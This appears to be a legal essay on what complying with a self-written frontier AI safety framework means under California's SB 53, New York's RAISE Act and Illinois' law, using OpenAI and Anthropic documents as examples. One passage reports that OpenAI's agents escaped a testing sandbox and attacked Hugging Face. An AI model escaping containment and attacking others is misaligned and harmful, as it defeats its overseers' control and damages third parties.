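# What It Means in Law to Comply with an AI Safety Framework the Developer Wrote Itself

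## The statutes and the duty to comply

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer of the most powerful AI models explains how it assesses and limits the risk that those models will contribute to a catastrophe. The leading developers published these frameworks before any state required them. California made them compulsory for the largest developers through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a third law in July 2026.

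In all three states the developer writes the framework, no official has to approve it, and the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to comply with it. None of the three legislatures defined "comply", so company lawyers, attorneys general and eventually judges will have to decide what compliance requires.

### From voluntary practice to statute

SB 53 followed SB 1047, an earlier bill on the largest AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Newsom also convened a working group in 2024 to propose a different policy. The group reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was intended to carry out its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called SB 53 "very light-touch" in its approach and much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September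 2025.

The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) help explain why developers write their own frameworks. The legislature found that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It therefore made the companies' practice a legal duty rather than writing safety standards of its own.

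### Who must have a framework

Coverage depends on the amount of computation used in training and the developer's revenue. Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

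Only large frontier developers are required to have a framework. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents and not making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the section on civil penalties names only large developers.

The legislature defined "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes some risks, including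 those from information already publicly accessible in much the same form and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss.

These limits also apply to the framework, which the legislature defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A developer's promises about privacy or copyright therefore fall outside the definition, though other laws may apply to them.

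### What the duty requires

The central provision, section 22757.12(a), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish ..." a framework that applies to its frontier models. Implementing and complying concern what the developer does after writing and publishing the framework, and the Act defines neither term.

One natural reading is that a developer implements a framework by putting the staff, tests and sign-off procedure in place, and complies with it by following it when a particular model comes up for release. On that reading, a company could set up a review board, as promised, and still break the law by releasing a model without consulting the board. The legislature treated the two as distinct elsewhere, in its ban on false statements, which covers statements about a developer's "implementation of, or compliance with" the framework.

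The words "comply with" are in the enacted section, and the penalty section repeats the requirement. They are easy to overlook. Even the Legislative Counsel's digest, the official summary at the top of the bill, omits them, describing the duty as to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

The Act lists topics, and the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each one. The developer chooses the approach. The Act sets no level of acceptable risk, prescribes no particular test and names no result that must stop a release. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it after publication, provided that it publishes any materially modified version with a justification within 30 days.

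A duty to comply at least makes disclosure reliable. The legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency", and a reader learns little about a company's safety practice from a framework that the company ignores. The text also supports a stronger reading of the duty. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises, among other things, the steps it took to "fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework". Legislators who wrote that phrase evidently expected a framework to contain requirements that a company can satisfy or fail to satisfy, and not just a description of its general outlook.

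Under section 5(b) of the bill, courts should construe the Act liberally to carry out its purposes. This helps courts interpret the Act, but does not settle how generously they should read a document that the defendant wrote.

### The separate wrongs

Section 22757.15(a) attaches civil penalties to four kinds of failure by a large frontier developer:

- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
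- making a statement that violates section 22757.12(e), the false-statement rule, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or the developer's compliance with its framework;
- failing to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone;
- failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

The Act itself sets out the duty to report incidents and the deadlines for doing so. The other three wrongs concern the framework, and a developer can commit any one of them without the others.

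Suppose a framework requires an outside laboratory to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer skips the test for one model and says so on the day of release. It has failed to comply with its framework, even if the framework itself is flawless and the developer's public statements are true. If it instead announces that it followed the framework, it has also made a false statement. A developer that runs every test it promised but understates the results in public may have complied with its framework and still violated the false-statement rule. And a developer that does everything in its framework can still be liable if the framework omits a topic that the Act requires.

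Whether a developer can use the Act's good-faith exception depends on which violation the attorney general alleges. The exception, in section 22757.12(e)(2), covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. It applies to "this subdivision", which contains the false-statement rule. The duty to comply is in subdivision (a), which has no such exception.

### New York's version

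The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an annual independent audit. The amendment removed both provisions and replaced the Act's "safety and security protocol" with California's frontier AI framework.

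Now that the deployment ban is gone, the meaning of "comply" matters more. A court could have applied the ban's "unreasonable risk" standard whatever the developer had written. Neither New York's nor California's frontier AI statute now has a general rule of that kind, so if a developer releases a model it should have held back, the attorney general has to look for the breach in the developer's own framework.

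Lawyers' summaries differ on whether New York penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework. A December 2025 article in the New York Law Journal said the attorney general could sue large developers that did not report as required or that made false statements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from January 2026, gave the same two grounds. Neither mentioned failure to follow the framework. After the amendment, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) both included that failure among the grounds for a penalty.

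The later summaries are right. Section 1427(1) in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the March amendment, lists the same four violations as California's law, the last of which is when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The summaries seem to differ mostly because of when they were written. Morrison Foerster based its January alert on the governor's press release and warned that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text.

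New York's definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk match California's, and the duty uses the same four verbs. The frameworks that the two laws require differ slightly, although Morrison Foerster calls them identical. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. "Handles" sounds more like a practice than "approaches," which can refer to an attitude, and a developer that describes its practice in detail gives an attorney general more statements to hold it to. Still, the difference is easy to overstate, since a company can describe a very permissive practice in detail.

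New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules implementing the Act, and those rules might eventually address what compliance involves. California gave no agency a comparable power.

### Illinois and the shared model

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework duty begins a year later. Illinois copied the four verbs and California's "approaches", and added the outside audit that New York had dropped. Each year an independent auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's framework section, which includes the duty to comply with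 the framework, and must describe any material deviations. The penalty section does not include the word "substantially", so the attorney general could sue over a lapse small enough that the auditor still finds substantial compliance that year.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Duty to comply | § 22757.12(a) | § 1421(1) | § 10(a) |
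| False-statement rule | § 22757.12(e)(1) | § 1421(4)(a) | § 10(f)(1) |
| Good-faith exception | § 22757.12(e)(2) | § 1421(4)(b) | § 10(f)(2) |
| Penalty for failing to comply | § 22757.15(a) | § 1427(1) | § 25(a) |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, § 10(d) |

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. One state's interpretation of "comply" will therefore probably influence the others, though no state's courts have to follow another's. Congress could make the question moot by preempting the state laws, which means displacing them with federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticised a proposed federal AI statute for its sweeping preemption of state AI laws.

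### A firm promise and a flexible one

In all three states, a framework must address the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether the developer's safeguards work. In California, the developer must describe its approach, but the Act does not require it to hire anyone.

Suppose one developer writes in its safety framework that an independent laboratory will test every frontier model before release, and another writes that it will arrange external testing where appropriate. Each then releases a frontier model that no outsider has tested. The first developer has failed to comply with its own framework, and proving this requires little more than its written commitment and evidence that no such test took place. The second can answer that it considered external testing, judged it inappropriate for this model, and so complied.

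The attorney general might argue that the flexible framework itself does not comply with the statute, because "where appropriate" hardly describes an approach. New York's requirement of detail would make that argument easier. But the objection is to the drafting, and the developer could meet it by adding a page of criteria loose enough to permit the same decision next time.

If two companies do the same thing, the one that promised more can be in breach while the other is not. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure under the duty to comply by promising less, unless a court can enforce some meaning of "appropriate" against the company that chose the word.

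## Which document binds the developer, and which of its sentences

A company has no general legal duty to follow a safety policy just because it wrote and published one, though the policy may matter in a contract or fraud case. SB 53 created such a duty for large frontier developers, but left each developer to write the framework it must comply with. When a developer amends its framework, the duty applies to the amended version without a new vote by the legislature.

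The Act uses a similar technique for federal documents. Under section 22757.13, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting safety incidents. A developer can then declare that it will meet the federal standard instead of California's, and any later failure to meet it violates the Act. Guidance documents don't normally bind anyone, so the obligation comes from the state statute. The Office may designate only a federal standard that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, whereas no official makes a comparable check on a developer's framework before it takes effect.

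### Does the Act hand lawmaking to a company?

SB 53 lets OpenAI decide what OpenAI can be penalised for. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, says it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Legislatures are supposed to make the law themselves, so a lawyer could turn that remark into a constitutional objection that the state has delegated lawmaking to a private company.

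The usual reply is that the legislature created the duty and the company only fills in its content. The legislature decided who needs a framework, which ten topics it must cover, how large the penalty can be and who can sue. Contract law works much the same way, since courts enforce terms that private parties wrote, and few people would say those parties were legislating.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. This is mainly a defence of the policy, but it also helps answer the legal objection, since the government keeps the power to check and punish.

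Whom the private rules bind also matters. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the best-known American case on private delegation, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. A frontier AI framework binds only the company that wrote it. That company is also the party most likely to raise the objection, as a defence to a penalty, and it would have to argue that the state wronged it by letting it choose its own rules. I doubt many courts would be sympathetic. Even if one were, the Act has a severability clause, so developers would probably still have to publish frameworks and avoid false statements about them.

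The objection is more persuasive as a complaint about policy. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that companies write the "(largely inadequate)" standards by which others grade them. Some evidence supports "inadequate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Those criteria demand far more than SB 53 does, so a low score is not a violation. But the study also found many aspects missing or under-specified, and a court cannot enforce a procedure that the company never wrote down.

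### Two documents at each company

To judge whether a developer complied with its framework, a reader has to know which document is the framework, and OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF) states that it is the company's frontier AI framework under California law. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026 and kept its older Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on severe risks. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said that the FGF applies the relevant parts of it to specific regulatory obligations.

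Anthropic had already made a similar division. On 19 December 2025 it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for SB 53. Anthropic said the Frontier Compliance Framework would be its compliance framework for SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain a voluntary safety policy. A footnote in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise leaves SB 53's definitions to "separate compliance frameworks".

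There are good reasons to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework the statute requires. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the statute and does not depend on a legal computing threshold. A company may also want to experiment with a safety policy without its lawyers treating each draft as a new source of liability.

But the arrangement also lets a company keep its more ambitious commitments outside the duty to comply. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. In the policy's third iteration, it gave up an earlier commitment to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It publicly argued that a company that paused alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. If the commitment had been in its SB 53 framework, Anthropic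 could still have dropped it, but the Act would have required it to publish a justification within 30 days. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed that "the central principle is trust", because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time.

SB 53 partly covers the voluntary documents, because its false-statement rule applies to statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. OpenAI could violate that rule if it wrote in the Preparedness Framework that it runs a test it does not run. The rule would be harder to apply to a promise that OpenAI made sincerely and later broke, and the duty to comply is most useful in such cases.

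I think the developer's labels should usually decide which document is the framework. The attorney general could argue that a voluntary policy counts regardless of its label, because the Act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework contains such protocols. But the Act refers to "a" framework covering all ten topics, and it gives the developer the job of writing and publishing it. If every safety document counted, companies would have a reason to publish fewer of them, which would work against the statute's goal of transparency.

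### When one document brings in the other

The label is less decisive when the framework refers to the voluntary policy. Under the contract-law doctrine of incorporation by reference, a document includes another's terms if it refers to them clearly enough to show that they are meant to apply. Merely mentioning the other document is not enough.

OpenAI's short section on responsibility for risk management identifies the company's responsible legal entities, mentions ongoing compliance reviews, and refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail" about deployment governance. This reference raises the question of whether OpenAI has to follow Appendix B.

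The wording alone probably does not bind OpenAI to Appendix B. "Additional detail" sounds like a suggestion for further reading, and OpenAI could easily have written that it will follow the procedures in the appendix. But it says elsewhere that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and SB 53 requires a framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure its processes are carried out. If OpenAI's short section describes those practices adequately, the appendix is only background. If the section is too thin, OpenAI would need the appendix to complete its framework, and could not then easily deny that the appendix is binding.

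None of this would make the whole Preparedness Framework binding, because a reference to one appendix on governance does not incorporate the company's capability thresholds or its rules on safeguards.

### The version in force on the day

These documents change often, so anyone alleging a breach also has to say when it happened. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The FGF did not exist then, and Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over the wording of the Preparedness Framework. A claim about a model released after 28 May has to start from the FGF.

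*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. If the rewrite changes Appendix B, which the FGF refers to, and a court treats the appendix as part of the FGF, the court would have to decide whether the FGF includes the appendix as it stood in May or as it currently stands. OpenAI would probably prefer the current version, since otherwise it would have to follow a procedure that it had replaced. But then a material change to the appendix would also be a material change to the FGF, and OpenAI would have to publish the change with a justification.

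The 30 days that the Act allows for publishing a change raise a harder problem. Suppose a developer's published framework requires a certain test before release. On 1 June the developer deletes the requirement internally, on 10 June it releases a model without the test, and on 30 June it publishes the new version. Did it comply with its framework on 10 June?

The developer can point out that the Act assumes a modification comes before its publication, so the new version already existed when the model came out. The attorney general can answer that the Act requires a developer to comply with a framework it has published, and on 10 June the only published framework required the test. The attorney general's argument seems better to me. If an unpublished amendment could excuse a breach, nobody outside the company could rely on the published text, and the legislature said it wanted more transparency.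 But the statute doesn't expressly say that an unpublished amendment has no effect, so a cautious developer would publish an amendment before relying on it.

OpenAI has also written its own procedure for amendments. Its legal department oversees updates, and the company says it will present material ones to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland. An informal change of plan before a launch would not satisfy that procedure.

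### Descriptions, aims, promises and conditions

After settling on a document and a date, a court would still have to decide which of the document's sentences a developer could violate. The FGF contains several kinds of sentences.

| Kind of sentence | Example from the FGF | What would depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of practice | OpenAI runs models in a sandbox and restricts outgoing connections by default | Routinely running models with open internet access |
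| Statement of an aim | OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity | Probably nothing a court could identify |
| Promise of an act | OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every 12 months | Letting a year pass without an assessment |
| Condition for deployment | OpenAI does not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds sufficient safeguards | Releasing such a model without them |

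Promises and conditions are easy cases unless the meaning of a term such as "unacceptable" or "sufficient" is disputed. Aims are fairly easy too. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments", which removes any doubt about their status, and a court would probably respect a similar label on particular goals in an SB 53 framework. A developer could not safely apply that label to the entire framework, because the Act requires developers to comply with their frameworks whatever they call them.

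Some sentences only give permission. In its section on external experts, OpenAI says that it "may" seek their input and that this "may" include independent evaluators. OpenAI could release a model that no outsider had tested and still comply with that section.

Parts of the FGF may also fall outside California's law. OpenAI wrote the document for both European and Californian law, and one of its four risk categories is harmful manipulation, such as the use of AI in election interference. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation as such. OpenAI could therefore argue that the manipulation passages are not part of its Californian framework, even though they appear in the same PDF. The attorney general would reply that OpenAI designated the whole FGF as its framework. I find OpenAI's argument stronger, because the Act's framework is limited to catastrophic risk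 and a company shouldn't lose that limit by combining two compliance documents. It would be sensible for companies to mark which passages serve which law.

### Can a developer violate a description?

Most of the FGF consists of descriptions, so most of it binds the developer only if descriptions do. SB 53 requires the developer to write a document that "describes how" it approaches ten topics, and then to comply with that document. This is awkward because it is less clear how to comply with a description than with an instruction.

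OpenAI could make a respectable case that a developer can't violate a sentence that only describes its current practice. OpenAI says that the FGF documents its "current" processes and that it expects its approach to evolve. If a description is inaccurate, the legislature already provided a remedy in the false-statement rule, which has a good-faith exception that the duty to comply lacks. Treating every inaccurate description as a failure to comply would let the attorney general avoid that exception by alleging noncompliance instead of a false statement. And if each sentence about current practice created a duty, lawyers would advise developers to describe less of what they do.

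The argument that descriptions can bind the developer starts from the word "comply". The Act requires the framework to consist largely of descriptions. If descriptions never bind, a developer could write its whole framework in the present tense and have nothing to comply with, and the duty to comply would have no effect. The legislature also called the framework's contents "protocols" and "requirements", which supports the same reading.

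The present tense is weak evidence that a sentence only describes what the company does. In a hospital manual, "the nurse counts the sponges before the surgeon closes the wound" is an instruction. OpenAI's most important condition has the same form. A model with excessive remaining risk "is not deployed" unless the company adds safeguards. OpenAI also says that it conducts reviews to ensure that its risk management functions "adhere to this Framework", which suggests that it expects its staff to follow the document.

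I think the better reading is that a developer must follow any procedure it describes, such as how it evaluates a model or decides on a release, until it changes the framework. Descriptions of its past research, its view of nuclear weapons or the state of the science contain nothing to follow, so errors in them should be handled under the false-statement rule. The good-faith exception would still apply in many cases, and developers could still change their procedures, provided that they publish material changes.

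A developer could write a softer obligation into its framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says that when a risk report describes safeguards, the company will either keep its practice in line with the description or report noteworthy deviations. If an SB 53 framework contained that clause, a properly reported deviation might count as compliance. Without such a clause, disclosing a deviation doesn't excuse it.

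A description that binds the developer may still require less than it first appears to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued in November, as the California Attorney General announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. Could a similar claim rest on OpenAI's statement in the FGF that it sandboxes models and restricts their outgoing connections by default?

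OpenAI would say that it did use a sandbox, even though the sandbox failed. It could add that the sentence appears in a passage about insider threats, and that the FGF's risk assessment and mitigation processes cover internal use only "in some cases". The attorney general would have to show that the environment was too poorly restricted to fit the description, which the escape alone would not prove.

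### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegation raises most of these questions. Forlini and Nolan reported that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them the FGF's risk tiers. The models' system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release, did not mention the tiers or have sections for the FGF's four risk categories.

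OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, which it again called the foundation of its approach. It said the FGF explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

OpenAI's FGF sets out three tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. It sets out none for harmful manipulation and calls its approach there "exploratory". Forlini and Nolan overstate the commitment when they describe it as giving each new model a tier from one to three in all four categories. So the allegation can cover three categories at most.

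For those three, OpenAI might have failed to assess the models against the tiers, or assessed them and failed to publish the results. These would be different violations, and the evidence for each comes from a different part of the text.

The sentence that most helps OpenAI on assessment is in section 2.2 of the FGF, where OpenAI says that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Read alone, that would let OpenAI skip the tiers whenever it had a reason to. But several nearby sentences have no such qualification. OpenAI says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm in all three categories, and that before deployment, covered models undergo evaluations designed to indicate whether they have reached a new tier. It also says that when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".

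The qualification makes more sense as allowing other methods where tiers don't work well, as with manipulation, than as permission to leave the tiers out of a release decision. But all of these sentences are descriptions, so the argument that OpenAI had to consult the tiers depends on treating a described procedure as binding.

Whether the FGF requires OpenAI to publish each model's tier is less clear than the allegation suggests. In section 4, OpenAI says it documents the results of its risk assessments in a model report and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting at launch. It does not say it will publish a tier for each model, and it could publish details of an assessment without including the tier.

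SB 53 fills part of this gap. OpenAI says its model reports are the transparency reports that the statute requires at each release, and those must summarise both the catastrophic-risk assessments conducted under the framework and their results. If OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was in a particular tier, that conclusion was a result, and leaving its substance out of the summary would arguably violate the publication duty, even if OpenAI had done everything it described in the FGF.

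OpenAI has a decent answer for cyber offense. It publicly rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, meaning that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously, which is close to the FGF's description of Tier 3. A reader who knows the rating therefore knows most of what they would have learned from the tier, and the Act requires a summary of results without prescribing the vocabulary. I would be surprised if a court imposed a large penalty for using one label instead of the other.

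However, if OpenAI relies on the Preparedness Framework for the assessments that the FGF describes, the Preparedness Framework begins to look like part of the binding framework. To keep it as a separate voluntary policy, OpenAI needs some other evidence that it followed the FGF.

The allegation is strongest on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so OpenAI has no equivalent rating to offer in place of a tier. OpenAI can argue that using its loss-of-control tiers was not yet practicable, since it calls most of them exploratory. But it wrote in the FGF that it *currently* estimates this risk. If it made that estimate for GPT-5.6 and Astra, the Act required it to publish a summary of the result with each model, under any heading. If it made no estimate, it departed from the procedure it had described.

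## Discretionary wording and judgment calls

A binding sentence can still leave the important decision to the developer. OpenAI's statement that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" is a mild example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compares 12 companies' frameworks, found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for actions as significant as pausing development.

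A developer can still violate its own framework when the wording gives it discretion. The developer can reserve judgment about whether to act at all, which measure to use, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The violations the attorney general can still allege depend on which of these decisions the developer reserved.

### Whether to act, and which measure to use

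"May" leaves a developer the most freedom. OpenAI writes that after an incident it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record what it learned. It could comply without ever holding one. "May consider" is even weaker, because a developer doesn't need permission to consider something.

"If necessary" and "where appropriate" require a little more. OpenAI says that its response teams investigate incidents and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". If a team concluded that containment was necessary and nobody acted, OpenAI would have departed from its framework. The case is harder if nobody considered whether containment was necessary. The attorney general would argue that the phrase makes action depend on a judgment, so someone has to make it. OpenAI could answer that necessity is a fact, so if containment was unnecessary, the failure to consider it did not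 affect compliance.

Treating necessity as a fact would put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because a court could then decide for itself whether containment was necessary and treat OpenAI's opinion only as evidence. A developer that wants a court to defer to its judgment needs to have actually judged whether containment was necessary.

The choice of measure works differently, because the developer has already said it will act. OpenAI says it "implements appropriate safety mitigations", which lets it choose between, say, filtering a model's answers and limiting who can use it. But it also says the mitigations are meant to reduce risk to acceptable levels, so it could not find a model dangerous and then choose to do nothing. It would also struggle to call a filter appropriate if its own testers had bypassed the filter every time they tried.

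A developer can narrow its discretion without giving it up. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve interim safeguards that "provide the same level of assurance" as the standard ones. Anthropic would have broken its policy if a different executive had approved the interim safeguards, or if these two had approved safeguards they knew to be weaker.

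*Silent Revision* also quotes the second version of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the company's document for SB 53, which describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic can choose the tests and, within reason, the interval, but it can't skip the independent review.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that developers tend to commit to "developing" mitigations instead of specifying them in advance. A company can meet that commitment with a research project that never produces a working safeguard.

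### Whether a model has crossed a threshold

Before deployment, OpenAI runs evaluations and compares the results with performance levels that it has "pre-determined" as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Its decision about whether the model has reached the threshold also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a model could exceed a pre-determined level without OpenAI having to conclude that it had reached the threshold.

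Developers have respectable reasons for this. When Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024, it explained that they might miss emerging risks or be too conservative. Most developers have made a similar choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. An outsider can check a benchmark score more easily than a holistic judgment, but the company still picks the benchmark, and a model may be dangerous in ways the benchmark doesn't measure.

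A judgment based on all the evidence at least requires someone to look at the evidence, and OpenAI is fairly specific about what it considers. It treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". It says it also uses further evidence to validate its evaluations, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model behave dangerously.

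OpenAI would depart from its described procedure if an expert's report confirmed a worrying score on a biology test and the people deciding whether the model had reached the threshold never read the report. It would also do so if staff chose the passing score after seeing the results. Either would be a departure even if the model was below the threshold. If the decision-makers read the report but gave it little weight for a reason they could explain, the attorney general would have to challenge the judgment itself, which is much harder.

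In this part of the FGF, OpenAI says that, out of caution, "we have treated" models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. This reassuring sentence probably creates no duty, because OpenAI is describing past decisions and doesn't say it will do the same next time.

### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The FGF's main condition on deployment is that OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm, and whether its safeguards are sufficient, when judging this. It does not say how probable a catastrophe can be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

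OpenAI is not unusual in this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. According to the study, a developer without a stated tolerance implicitly defines acceptable risk through the mitigations it chooses. The deployment condition then becomes nearly circular, because the main evidence that a risk was acceptable is that the company accepted it.

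But under any reading of "acceptable," OpenAI would violate the condition if its own decision-makers concluded that a model's risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway. OpenAI also says that it documents a justification for accepting the risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. It would be in breach if it wrote no justification or left out those conditions. OpenAI doesn't say when it writes the justification, but one written after the attorney general's first letter would be poor evidence of why it released the model.

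It is harder to show that the wrong person accepted the risk, because OpenAI says that a model "may be approved" without saying by whom. It mentions recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and leaves further detail on governance to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which may not be binding.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more exact. It gave the decision whether to go ahead to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. But if the case for going ahead relied heavily on the risks that other companies' models already posed, it also required approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. A chief executive who went ahead on that argument without asking the board would have broken a clear rule. The policy is voluntary, but a developer could put the same rule in its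 SB 53 framework.

### Breaches of procedure and of substance

A developer breaches its framework procedurally when it skips or fakes a step that the framework describes, and substantively when it takes every step but reaches a decision that the framework doesn't allow.

| What went wrong | Example | Type of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made the decision | The company releases a model without anyone asking whether outside testing was appropriate | Procedure |
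| The wrong person made it | A product manager approves a release that the framework reserves for the chief executive | Procedure |
| The decision-makers ignored required evidence | They never read the red-teaming results that the framework tells them to consider | Procedure |
| The stated reason was not the real one | The record says the risk was low, but the executives never considered the risk and only wanted to launch before a competitor | Procedure |
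| No reasonable developer could have reached the result | The company calls its safeguards sufficient after testers defeated them on every attempt | Substance |

Giving a false reason is a procedural failure, though it may look like a substantive one, because the framework required a judgment about risk and nobody made one. The executives made a commercial decision and then described it as a safety decision. Mixed motives are different, because a company in a hurry can still sincerely believe that a risk is acceptable.

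A court could find a procedural breach without deciding how dangerous the model was. That makes procedural commitments easier to enforce than substantive ones, and companies seem to find them easier to accept. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised a roughly annual review by an outside party, but said it would focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could report that Anthropic had failed to publish a risk report on time, but judging whether the report's conclusion was right was outside the review's focus.

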